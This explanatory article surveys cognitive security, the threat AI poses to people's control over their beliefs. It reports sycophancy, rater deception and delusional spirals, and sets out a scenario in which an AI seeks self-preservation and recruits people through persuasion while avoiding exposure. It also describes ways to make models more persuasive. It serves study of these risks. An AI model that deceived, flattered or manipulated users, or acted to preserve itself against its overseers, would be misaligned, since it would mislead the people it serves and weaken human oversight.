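# Cognitive security: how AI could erode human control over beliefs and actions

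## What cognitive security means and what could threaten it

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who called in May 2026 for a concerted effort on cognitive security, defined it as "the ability of humans to maintain control over their beliefs and actions". The term comes from information warfare, where it meant defending whole populations against propaganda. AI safety researchers have since used it to ask whether individuals who talk to AI systems, or whom someone else targets with such systems, still make up their own minds.

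Steinhardt pointed to three kinds of threat that already occur. The first is persuasion. The best language models (the systems behind chatbots) now match people at changing political opinions, and further training in persuasion makes them better at it. The second is AI-associated delusions, fixed false beliefs that arise or grow during long chatbot use. The press calls this "AI psychosis", and some of the people affected had no history of mental illness. The third is impersonation. Scammers used live deepfaked video to pose as the chief financial officer and other staff of the engineering firm Arup, and an employee on the call wired them $25.6 million in 15 transfers. Steinhardt thinks many of these harms still fall on people who were already vulnerable, such as children, the elderly and people with mental illness. But the Arup employee was an ordinary finance professional, and Steinhardt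 expects the harms to reach a wider range of people as the systems improve.

These cases differ more than their shared name suggests. The Arup employee reasoned well enough from false information. Someone with delusions has lost the ability to check whether their beliefs are true. A voter persuaded by a chatbot may have lost nothing if the arguments were good.

### From information warfare to AI safety

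The idea of cognitive security is older than the term. In 1994 the defence analyst Martin Libicki divided attacks on computer networks into three kinds. Physical attacks damage hardware, syntactic attacks, such as viruses, disrupt how a system runs, and semantic attacks leave the system working but mislead whoever relies on it. Between 2001 and 2003 a group at Dartmouth College studied semantic attacks and renamed them "cognitive attacks", as Thompson and Guillory (2025) recount in *The history of the semantic hacking project* (Thompson was a member of the group). A 1999 share fraud illustrates this kind of attack. Three people bought stock in NEI Webworld, a defunct company, for 5 to 17 cents a share, then posted more than 500 messages on internet boards, under many names, claiming that a buyout was coming. The price reached $15 within a day, and they made $364,000 without breaking into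 any computer system.

Rand Waltzman, who managed a research programme on social media at DARPA, the US military's research agency, usually gets credit for the phrase "cognitive security". The interview page *#1 Rand Waltzman on Cognitive Security* credits him with coining it, but the page belongs to the Information Professionals Association, which he co-founded. The phrase dates back to at least 2014, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence announced a meeting to "establish the field of Cognitive Security" in its spring symposia programme (AAAI, 2014). Waltzman was among the organisers, and Tim Hwang was the main contact. *Automated Influence and the Challenge of Cognitive Security* (Rajtmajer and Susser, 2020) traces the phrase to a later report, which Waltzman wrote in 2015.

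*The Weaponization of Information*, Waltzman's (2017) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, brought the phrase to a wider public. His examples were attacks on what crowds believe. In one, from April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House, and the US stock market lost and regained roughly $136 billion within about five minutes. Waltzman said an attacker would split a population into communities, find out who in each is most susceptible to which messages, learn which stories dominate there, push a rival story, and adjust it in real time as people react. He distinguished cognitive security, where attackers seek influence over large groups as the goal in itself, from computer security, where they trick a few employees to get into a machine. Much of this wording came from *A Center for Cognitive Security*, his draft proposal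 for a research centre that would build defences against such campaigns.

The military sense of cognitive security assumes an attacker, usually a hostile state, and a population that its own government defends. The AI-safety sense concerns individual people, and there may be no attacker. For example, a chatbot can reinforce a user's delusion because its training rewarded agreeable answers, although no one intended that result.

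The two senses can conflict. Rajtmajer and Susser consider how a security service might respond to foreign propaganda. It could label or remove the material, but it could also use "defensive manipulation", targeting its own citizens with counter-messages that rely on the same clickbait and emotional appeals. This might protect citizens from a foreign power's manipulation, but only by having their own government manipulate them. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, Rajtmajer and Susser note that people will accept more drastic security measures when the threatened harm is graver. They think the bar for defensive manipulation is very high and doubt that anyone has shown the threat to be grave enough.

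Newer definitions try to cover both uses. The Stanford task force for which Yin and Heng wrote *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI* defines cognitive security as protection against hazardous influence over processes such as perception, reasoning and judgement. Yin and Heng focus on how people reach conclusions more than on what they conclude, and they worry most about attacks that change this process. Such attacks are hard to notice because the victim would need the damaged faculty to notice them. Computer-security practitioners have their own model. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* (Schneier, 2026) describes K. Melton's scheme, which divides the mind into five layers and places most "exploits" in fast, automatic interpretation, before conscious thought begins. The scheme is an analogy with computers and provides no evidence about how often such exploits work.

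*Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of cognitive security on truth, whereas Steinhardt bases his on control. It considers people cognitively secure to the degree that they use true and constructive information, in preference to other kinds, to reach judgements and decisions that fit the facts. The word "constructive" excludes true statements chosen to mislead. Researchers can measure cognitive security in this sense by testing how well people tell true claims from false ones, how they act, and what they pass on to others. Sound belief does not guarantee sound action. In the paper's simulations, people share claims they rate as probably false once sharing brings enough social reward. But under the truth-based definition, someone who weighs the evidence freely and reaches the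 wrong conclusion scores low, and the definition says little about whose values a decision serves. A definition based on control handles both issues better, but control is harder to measure.

Cognitive liberty is a proposed right to govern one's own mind, including freedom from forced interference and freedom to alter one's consciousness with drugs or devices. The neuroethicist Wrye Sententia and the lawyer Richard Glen Boire coined the term. Cognitive security is a condition rather than a right, and a person can lose it even when nobody has broken the law.

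### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and nudging

Whether the persuaded voter has lost anything depends on how the persuasion worked. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), from a team mostly at Google DeepMind, provides the most widely useful set of distinctions. It defines persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person can at least in theory resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. One of its examples, a fitness coach who wants a client to exercise more, can be extended to illustrate the other forms of influence as well.

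When the coach sets out the medical evidence on exercise, that is rational persuasion. The client gets reasons and evidence, and can look them up, dispute them or decide that they don't outweigh an extra hour in bed. If the coach instead shames the client about her body, she may sign up to escape the shame, knowing no more about exercise than before. This is manipulation, which is influence that works by getting around or weakening a person's ability to reason. If the coach invents a test result that shows the client's heart failing, the manipulation is also deception, which means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief.

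Coercion can control what the client does without changing her beliefs. If the coach threatens to publish her private photographs unless she turns up, she understands her situation perfectly but has no acceptable way out. Blackmail like this is why a definition of cognitive security has to mention actions as well as beliefs.

Nudging is the mildest of the five. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term, which means arranging choices so that people tend to pick one option while every option stays open. For example, the coach books the client into a Tuesday class by default, and she can cancel with one tap. A default works partly through inertia, and El-Sayed and colleagues count the exploitation of mental shortcuts as a mark of manipulation, but they also require that the influence be likely to degrade the person's decision-making. A default that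 the client knows about and can easily undo hardly degrades her decision-making, though one that she never sees, with the cancel button four menus deep, might do so.

Older accounts require manipulation to be intentional and covert, and both requirements matter for AI. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative *outputs* by their likely effect on the reader, so their definition applies whether or not a language model intends anything. Their definition of deception is stricter, so a chatbot that repeats an error from its training text misinforms the user but doesn't deceive her. Much everyday manipulation is also overt. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists nagging, guilt trips and the threat to sulk, all of which the target can see. It also lists gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on the manipulator's.

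Some philosophers dispute that manipulation bypasses reason. For example, a politician who puts biblical references in a speech so that religious voters will think he shares their faith is relying on them to draw an inference. Their reasoning works, but he has given them misleading evidence. Cases like this suggest that the test should cover bad inputs to reasoning as well as damage to the reasoning itself.

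Rational persuasion and manipulation are also hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede, because a coach can cite evidence and shame the client at the same time. An experiment that finds how much a chatbot changed people's minds has measured persuasion in the broad sense. Researchers must also examine what the chatbot wrote to learn how much of the effect was due to manipulation. Even rational persuasion can lead to harm. Someone can rationally persuade a carer to give a child a nutritious meal when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to it.

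### How preference training can produce flattery

A chatbot can do something close to manipulating users without anyone intending it to, because of how developers make chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, summarises that process.

1. The developer trains a large network on an enormous body of text until it predicts well how a text will continue. The result can write fluently but has no particular tendency to be useful.
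2. People compare alternative answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second system, the preference model, to predict those choices. It gives any answer a score.
4. The chatbot writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The last three steps are called preference training. Companies now add other material, including synthetic examples based on documents that set out how the model should behave, but human feedback is still central.

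The weakness of training on preferences is that raters may prefer a less accurate answer. Suppose a user calls their plan for a café brilliant but has overlooked that the rent exceeds any likely income. One answer praises the plan and another mentions the rent. A rater who misses the flaw, or who simply enjoys the warmer answer, will choose the praise. A model that learns from many such choices becomes sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

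Training can turn a slight bias among raters into a settled habit in a chatbot. In the standard method, a preference model that gives two answers the scores *a* and *b* predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). If raters pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100, the preference model will learn to score the flattering answer about 0.2 higher. That margin is small, but training pushes the chatbot toward flattery every time the choice comes up.

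Raters also mostly judge an answer when they read it, a year before the café fails. Sharma and colleagues note that most preference data record such short-term preferences, so a model can keep getting better at pleasing people without serving their longer-term interests. Sycophancy is not inevitable, however, because raters who check facts would mark flattery down, and developers can train against it directly.

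### Situational disempowerment

Sycophancy describes how a model behaves. To study what happens to the user, Sharma and colleagues introduced the concept of situational disempowerment. People are situationally disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. A conversation with an AI system is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions.

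Their example is a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. Or she might have the facts right but, under pressure she doesn't notice, conclude that economic need should override conservation, which is not what she cares about. The example works equally well if the assistant talks her into conservation instead. Or she might see the forest accurately and value it, but run short of time and ask the assistant to write her public comment. If the comment misstates her position and she sends it, her action doesn't reflect her values, even though her beliefs and judgement are intact.

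The definition excludes many things people worry about. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself. For example, a sailor who has satellite navigation isn't disempowered by no longer being able to steer by the stars. A change in behaviour doesn't count in itself either. Nor does deference, since children rightly defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to let others decide for them. These are disempowering only when they lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt values that aren't their own, or act against their own values.

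Disempowerment and manipulation overlap, but either can happen without the other. An honest adviser with bad data can disempower someone without manipulating them. A coach who shames a client into exercise she had always wanted to do has manipulated her, even though her action fits her values.

It is hard to judge whether a person's values are "authentic". Sharma and colleagues define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations and that each person has to discover. A transcript rarely shows what those principles are, and someone whose opinion changes during a conversation may have discovered a value or lost one. The team therefore mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could disempower the user, and found it severe in only a small fraction of conversations.

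### Did anyone ever have control?

One objection to Steinhardt's definition is that nobody has the control it describes. People take their beliefs from parents, teachers, friends, newspapers and advertisements, and they can't choose them at will. Nobody can simply decide to believe that Paris is in Spain, for example. On this view, people have only ever been one influence among many on their own beliefs. Shutting out the other influences wouldn't be good either, since people help each other by challenging one another's beliefs.

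This seems right as a point about the word "control", but most of the concept survives if we replace "control" with "influence one can inspect and refuse". People can inspect an influence if they can find out that it is at work, where it comes from and what reasons come with it. They can refuse it if they can say no without unbearable consequences. This definition classifies the coach's methods roughly as one would want. The client can inspect the medical evidence and reject it. She can't properly inspect the invented test result because she can't tell that it is invented. She can inspect the blackmail but can't refuse it. The default booking is harmless as long as she knows about it and can cancel.

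The amended definition also has two problems. People accept most of what they know on trust, so the test has to be whether they could check it if they had reason to. The more serious problem is that someone sliding into delusion with a chatbot can read every message and close the window at any time. That person formally passes the test, even though their capacity to inspect and refuse has failed, which is why Yin and Heng put the process of reasoning at the centre. The definition has to include the capacity to inspect and refuse, which makes cognitive security a matter of degree.

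It also changes what one has to show in order to call AI a threat. Pointing out that chatbots influence people is not enough, because everything does. The claim has to be that AI makes influence harder to inspect or refuse than teachers, advertisers and newspapers do, or that it wears down people's ability to try. It could do so by several routes:

- Persuasion at scale, in which AI systems change beliefs or choices on behalf of whoever runs them, with good arguments or bad ones.
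- Manipulation, including deception, and also flattery that no one intended.
- Loss of contact with reality, when long conversations confirm and enlarge a false belief.
- Impersonation and blackmail, which supply false evidence about who is speaking or attach a threat to saying no.
- The habit of handing one's judgement to a machine, until checking its answers no longer seems worth the effort.

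## Theoretical arguments for and against a growing threat

People who expect AI to become a greater threat to cognitive security mostly base their arguments on how developers train AI systems, who pays for them and how societies will use them. Sceptics mostly base theirs on how people treat what they hear. Nearly all of these arguments include at least one premise that would need empirical testing.

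### Training that rewards approval

Steinhardt's case for a growing threat goes back to an essay from early 2023, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*. Its core is an argument about preference training:

1. Developers train chatbots to earn high ratings from people.
2. A misleading answer sometimes earns a higher rating than an honest one.
3. Larger models with more training data tend to acquire whatever abilities raise their score, including complicated strategies that smaller models can't carry out.
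4. Future models will therefore mislead people more often and more skilfully.

Steinhardt calls behaviour deceptive if it misleads the model's supervisor and earns at least as much reward as doing the task properly. This definition is looser than the usual one because it doesn't require intent. He expects the problem to grow as models get more data, longer conversations and more freedom to act. More rating data would reveal raters' blind spots, and longer conversations would reveal a user's politics, fears and wishes. A system that can act online could manufacture evidence, for example by answering a question on a web forum from fake accounts and then citing the answer.

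Outright lying might appear suddenly as models become more capable. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a lie that raters miss gets 6.5, and a lie that they catch gets 1. If a lie succeeds with probability *p*, its average score is 6.5*p* + (1 − *p*), which exceeds 6 only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. A model that maximizes its score would therefore switch from never lying to always lying as its chance of fooling raters rose from 90% to 92%. Steinhardt expects a smoother change in practice, because some questions are easier to lie about than others. Still, the example suggests that a low rate of lying today is weak evidence of how often more capable models will lie. Raters rarely penalize flattery heavily, so it has no such threshold.

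Developers can weaken the argument by changing what earns a high score. If the honest answer in the example got 6.4 instead of 6, lying would raise the expected score only if it succeeded more than 98% of the time. Still, the evidence since 2023 mostly supports Steinhardt. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, concluded that deception had gone from a speculative concern to a demonstrated risk in language models and AI agents. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou optimised language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and found that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Their result shows that competition can produce deception even when nobody asks for it, though they didn't test whether real customers would believe the claims.

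### Practice, stamina and money

Chatbots also have far more conversations than any person. Steinhardt's 2026 essay *Cognitive Security as an AI Safety Cause Area* estimates that 2.5 billion messages, at a conservative 10 words each, contain 25 billion words. The average person speaks about 15,000 words a day and would need about 4,500 years to say as much. If practice makes people better at influencing others, a model that learned from this much conversation could become better at it than anyone alive.

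However, the estimate measures exposure, which helps only if the developer trains on the conversations and can tell which replies worked. A salesperson finds out whether the customer bought, but a chatbot developer seldom finds out whether a new belief lasted a month. The developer more often learns whether the user liked a reply or kept talking. Models should therefore get better at pleasing users and keeping them talking before they improve at lasting persuasion.

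*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) lists other advantages of AI systems. They can draft many replies and send the most promising one, and they don't get tired or worry about their reputation. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may see them every few months, while a chatbot can check in as often as works best. The paper also lists handicaps. AI systems have no body or first-hand experience, many people distrust new technology and the companies behind it, and people may feel less pressure to conform when they are alone with a machine. Some of this is out of date, since the Arup scammers gave their false identities faces and voices.

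Many governments and companies would pay for more persuasive AI. Steinhardt names governments that want to control their citizens, developers that want engagement and advertisers that want sales. Advertisers alone spent more than $700 billion in 2021, about 0.75% of world GDP. The designers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, explicitly optimised it for the number of exchanges per session. According to an in-house study, it averaged 23, compared with nine when people text each other. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, compares today's clickbait and scams to guessing a password by trying every combination. He expects AI systems to get better at predicting which message will work on whom, and when.

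These incentives make it very likely that people will try to use AI in this way, but not that they will succeed. The same incentives existed long before chatbots, and companies also have a reason to be trustworthy, because customers stop using products that obviously deceive them. As Burtell and Woodside point out, this risk only discourages deception that users are likely to notice.

### How true facts can feed a false belief

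A chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose a user thinks a false idea has a 10% chance of being true and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with five true, independent facts that support the idea. Each fact is twice as likely to turn up if the idea is true as if it is false, so it doubles the odds under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Five doublings raise the odds from 1:9 to 32:9, which makes the user about 78% sure of the false idea.

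The user calculates correctly but treats the five facts as a fair sample. If the chatbot would have found five supporting facts whether or not the idea was true, they are no evidence for it, and a user who knows this should stay at 10%. Even a slight suspicion that the chatbot is selective should make the user much more cautious. Suppose a fact from a fair source supports the idea 60% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false, and the user thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the chatbot passes on only supporting facts. Five supporting facts out of five then suggest selection, and the user should move only to about 21%.

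*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves a more general result. In its model, a user picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to how likely it seems and tells the chatbot, which supplies examples that fit. Averaged over many users, beliefs don't change, because the examples only reproduce what users already expected. But each user who keeps hearing examples that fit one hypothesis becomes surer of it, whether or not it is true.

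An experiment tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds with a chatbot to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. An example such as 8-10-12 seems to confirm the guess "numbers that go up by two" and doesn't reveal that it is wrong. Of those who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, yet the group's average confidence rose by 5.4 points. When the chatbot showed even numbers from a random list instead, 29.5% found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. The puzzle was abstract and had low stakes, and more people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating, so the confidence figures are less reliable than the discovery rates.

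Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer exchanges, in which a user and a chatbot respond to each other for 100 rounds. The user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user states an opinion, hears one piece of evidence from the chatbot and updates by Bayes' rule. In some rounds the chatbot flatters the user by presenting whatever evidence best supports that opinion, which it may invent. In the others it reports a true piece of evidence chosen at random. The user almost never became at least 99% sure of the false claim when the chatbot was always impartial, but did so in half of the conversations when it always flattered. Flattery in only 10% of replies was enough to raise the rate significantly.

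The team then tried two protections. Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the problem, but the chatbot could still mislead users by choosing which truths to tell them. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. These users soon spotted a chatbot that flattered them most of the time, so a moderately sycophantic one did more damage. They also found selective truths harder to detect than inventions. Chandra and colleagues note that two men whose delusions were reported in the press came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling.

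The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" could mislead. The simulated users who became deluded half of the time reasoned correctly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot was impartial. By probability theory, users who start from even odds with a correct picture of the chatbot can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. That could still be many people among a billion users, but this limit means that the size of the threat depends largely on how many users mistake a flattering chatbot for an impartial one.

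The simulated users also hear only from the chatbot. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models a user whose beliefs can settle in either an accurate or a delusional state, and finds that strong, authentic outside evidence can return the user to the accurate state. If that is right, isolation should make spirals worse, and a friend who argues back should help.

Real chat transcripts are consistent with a feedback loop between user and chatbot. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore et al., 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages much better than one in which the chatbot merely echoed the user. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. The largest accumulated effect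 was of the chatbot's delusional messages on its own later ones. These results are evidence that one message helps predict the next, but they don't show that one causes the other. An experiment could show cause, but it would be unethical to run. The study also can't show how common such loops are, because its sample contained only people who had had delusions.

### When everyone has the same adviser

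Burtell and Woodside also worry that if machines do most of the persuading, and a few models advise nearly everyone, people's beliefs will come to resemble the views the models express. Those beliefs would then depend on the small group of people who run the models, or on commercial incentives, which might favour beliefs that make customers more predictable or profitable.

Shared advice can make a group less reliable even when it makes each member better informed. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. If they all follow one adviser who is right 90% of the time, each person will be right more often, but the majority will be right only 90% of the time.

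People's mistakes were never independent, because they read the same newspapers and went to the same schools. An adviser who was right 99% of the time would also be right more often than the crowd. The argument is also in tension with the one about flattery, because a model that gives everyone the same answer makes their beliefs more alike, while one that agrees with everyone drives them further apart. Both could happen, but on any one question the two effects work against each other.

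### Persuasion as a route to power

So far the danger has come from people with something to gain, or from training that went wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that pursues goals of its own, including self-preservation. Until robots can do most physical work, such a system would need people to supply it with power and hardware. It could get their help if it were far more persuasive than any human. In a strict hierarchy, it might need only the leader's help. A dictator, for example, might do what the system wanted in return for technological or political advantages. The system could use this influence to get more data centres and less regulation, which would make it more powerful.

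The argument assumes that someone will build a system with such goals and that persuasion far above the human level is possible. Bengio and colleagues compare such persuasion to an adult persuading a child, and to Go, where AI systems found strategies that the best players had never imagined. But a Go program can play against itself millions of times, and each game has a clear winner, whereas a system learning to persuade has no copy of a human mind to practise on. The board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances, provides some evidence on both sides. Burtell and Woodside describe a program that trained only against itself and then played very badly with programs trained on human games. Meta later built Cicero, which predicts what the other players intend and tailors its messages to them, and it came first in an online tournament against 21 people.

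A system that tried to recruit people would also risk exposure, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. If each person it approached had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody had done so after 50 approaches would be about 8%. They reply that it could build trust first, or nudge people who were already choosing between two options. It might also accept the risk if its developers were about to shut it down. Nudging undecided people is the more worrying possibility, because it wouldn't require superhuman persuasion and would give them little to report.

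### Losing influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system plotting against them. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. As AI replaces that work and thought, institutions will have less reason to serve people. Losses of control in one area could speed up losses in the others, since economic power shapes politics and culture. At some point, people might be unable to reverse the process.

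*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to states that live on oil revenue and so need little labour or support from their citizens. The comparison is useful, but the paper overstates it by claiming that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. These governments provide their citizens with substantial benefits but very little political influence. Sharma and colleagues describe an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the teams' output is cheaper or better but doesn't reflect human values, important work could come to reflect those values less, even while people still hold the jobs.

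*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the erosion of human control starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It presents social media as proof that this has already begun, saying that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. These claims are large and disputed, and the paper cites only one work for them, from 2014.

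Critics question whether the process would run to completion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of meaningful influence and the permanent absence of any realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI doesn't guarantee either. Cognitive security matters most to the argument here, because citizens who can't tell that institutions have stopped serving them are unlikely to act while they still can, though even a perfect understanding of their situation wouldn't guarantee them power.

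### Why people may be harder to mislead

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much less gullible than most of these arguments imply. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that if people had believed whatever they heard, listening to others would eventually have harmed them more than it helped, and they would have done better to stop. Instead they evolved what Mercier, Dan Sperber and colleagues call epistemic vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and weigh the arguments. Mercier concludes that most mass persuasion fails, and that propaganda works mainly when it tells people what they are already inclined to believe.

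This is a good reason to doubt that a clever enough system could talk anyone into anything in one conversation. It is less reassuring about flattery, because comparing a claim with one's existing beliefs does little good when the chatbot agrees with them. People also learned to judge speakers by living among other people, and the same cues may mislead them about a chatbot, which looks competent after answering a hundred questions correctly and has no obvious stake in the next answer. Even if most people have good judgement, scammers can still succeed because they need only a few victims.

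Rival persuaders may also cancel each other out. If both parties in an election have equally good AI, voters may end up roughly where they started. This seems plausible for elections, but nobody funds a rival to argue against a scammer or a lonely person's companion chatbot. Even in politics, Burtell and Woodside expect AI to favour whoever has more money, data and expertise. A population's average belief can also stay the same while each person becomes more confident, as in Batista and Griffiths's result, so an unchanged average doesn't prove that no harm was done.

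There may be a limit to how persuasive AI can become. There are only so many good arguments for a position, people will read only so much, and some beliefs rest on loyalties that arguments barely affect. Steinhardt replies that training models to persuade still makes them more persuasive. This shows that models haven't reached the limit, but not how far away it is. The limit may also be much higher for a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year than for a chatbot that has one conversation with an average person.

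The most hopeful argument is that the abilities that make AI persuasive can also help people reason. A chatbot can raise an objection that none of the user's friends would think of. Burtell and Woodside suggest training AI systems to spot deceptive language from other AI systems and warn the user. In the number puzzle, people did about five times better with random examples than with the chatbot's usual ones, so a simple design change can make a large difference. But a rule against stating falsehoods wouldn't be enough, because selected truths can also mislead. Users would also have to choose the less agreeable chatbot, and they would still be trusting an AI system if they couldn't check its warnings.

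### What evidence would decide the question

The calculations with Bayes' rule and the jury theorem can be checked without experiments. Whether people lose something valuable when they willingly let machines decide is partly a question of values. Most of the other claims are empirical. Those about single conversations are the easiest to test, and those about gradual disempowerment are the hardest, because clear evidence of it might appear only once it was difficult to reverse.

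| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training makes models more misleading | Misleading answers increase with more preference training, above all where raters can't check the facts | Misleading answers become rarer as models improve |
| Users mistake flattering chatbots for impartial ones | Hand-picked facts raise users' confidence as much as a fair sample does, even after a warning | Users discount facts that always agree with them |
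| Shared advisers make beliefs more alike | Over months, regular users' opinions and mistakes converge more than those of non-users | Regular users' opinions stay as varied, or grow further apart |
| AI could persuade far better than any person | AI gets wary people to take costly actions against their own interests more often than expert human persuaders do | Newer models stop improving at about the level of the best people |
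| People lose their say as AI replaces their work | Governments and companies respond less to the public where AI has replaced more labour | They stay equally responsive, or people regain influence after losing it |
| People filter messages well | False claims persuade much less than true ones, even from a fluent and trusted chatbot | True and false claims persuade equally well |
| Rival persuaders cancel out | People who hear AI systems argue both sides end up no less accurate and no more extreme | The side with more money or data wins, whatever the facts |
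| AI improves people's reasoning | People judge new claims better after they stop using the chatbot | They do better only while they are using it, or worse afterwards |

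## Experiments on changing people's opinions

Most experiments on whether AI persuades better than people do, and on whether people filter out false claims, use the same design. Participants rate a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), have a text conversation with a chatbot that argues for it, and then rate it again. Researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group, which either skips the conversation or chats with an AI system about something neutral. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings.

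Suppose both groups start at 40, and the people who heard the arguments end at 52 while the control group ends at 42. The effect is 10 points, because people would have moved two points anyway just from thinking about the question again. Since people were assigned to the conversations at random, a large difference between large groups almost certainly comes from the conversation. But an average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest didn't move.

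### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

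Conversation worked better than a written message. Talking with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, moved people 2.94 points further than reading a 200-word argument from it, a 41% larger effect. For the larger GPT-4.5, the gain was 52%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear benefit from interaction, but it was a smaller study. A month after the conversations, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

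Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. How the developer trained the model after that mattered more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points and the August 2024 version by 8.62, although the two are probably the same size. The team estimates that a hundredfold increase in computing power would increase persuasiveness less than whatever OpenAI changed in those seven months.

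The team also tried two ways of training models to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no measurable difference. The other method resembled preference training, but used changes of opinion instead of approval. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This added 2.32 points to the persuasiveness of models whose code and weights are public, and 0.63 points to that of commercial models. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

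Developers rarely learn from ordinary use whether a chatbot changed anyone's mind, but anyone who can pay for tens of thousands of survey conversations can find out. An actor without a large model of its own could also get around any limits the big companies put on their models.

The researchers gave the chatbots one of eight instructions on how to argue. The most effective was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which moved people's opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that political campaigners rate highly did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length.

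The common factor seemed to be claim density, the number of fact-checkable statements the chatbot made in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions the team tried.

The instruction to use facts cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of two experiments. These figures come from a version of GPT-4o with web search, which rated 466,769 claims and agreed closely with professional fact-checkers on a sample. It judged 81% of the claims accurate overall. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. These combinations made about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven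 (30%) were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was under six claims per conversation, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

### Does it help to know the listener?

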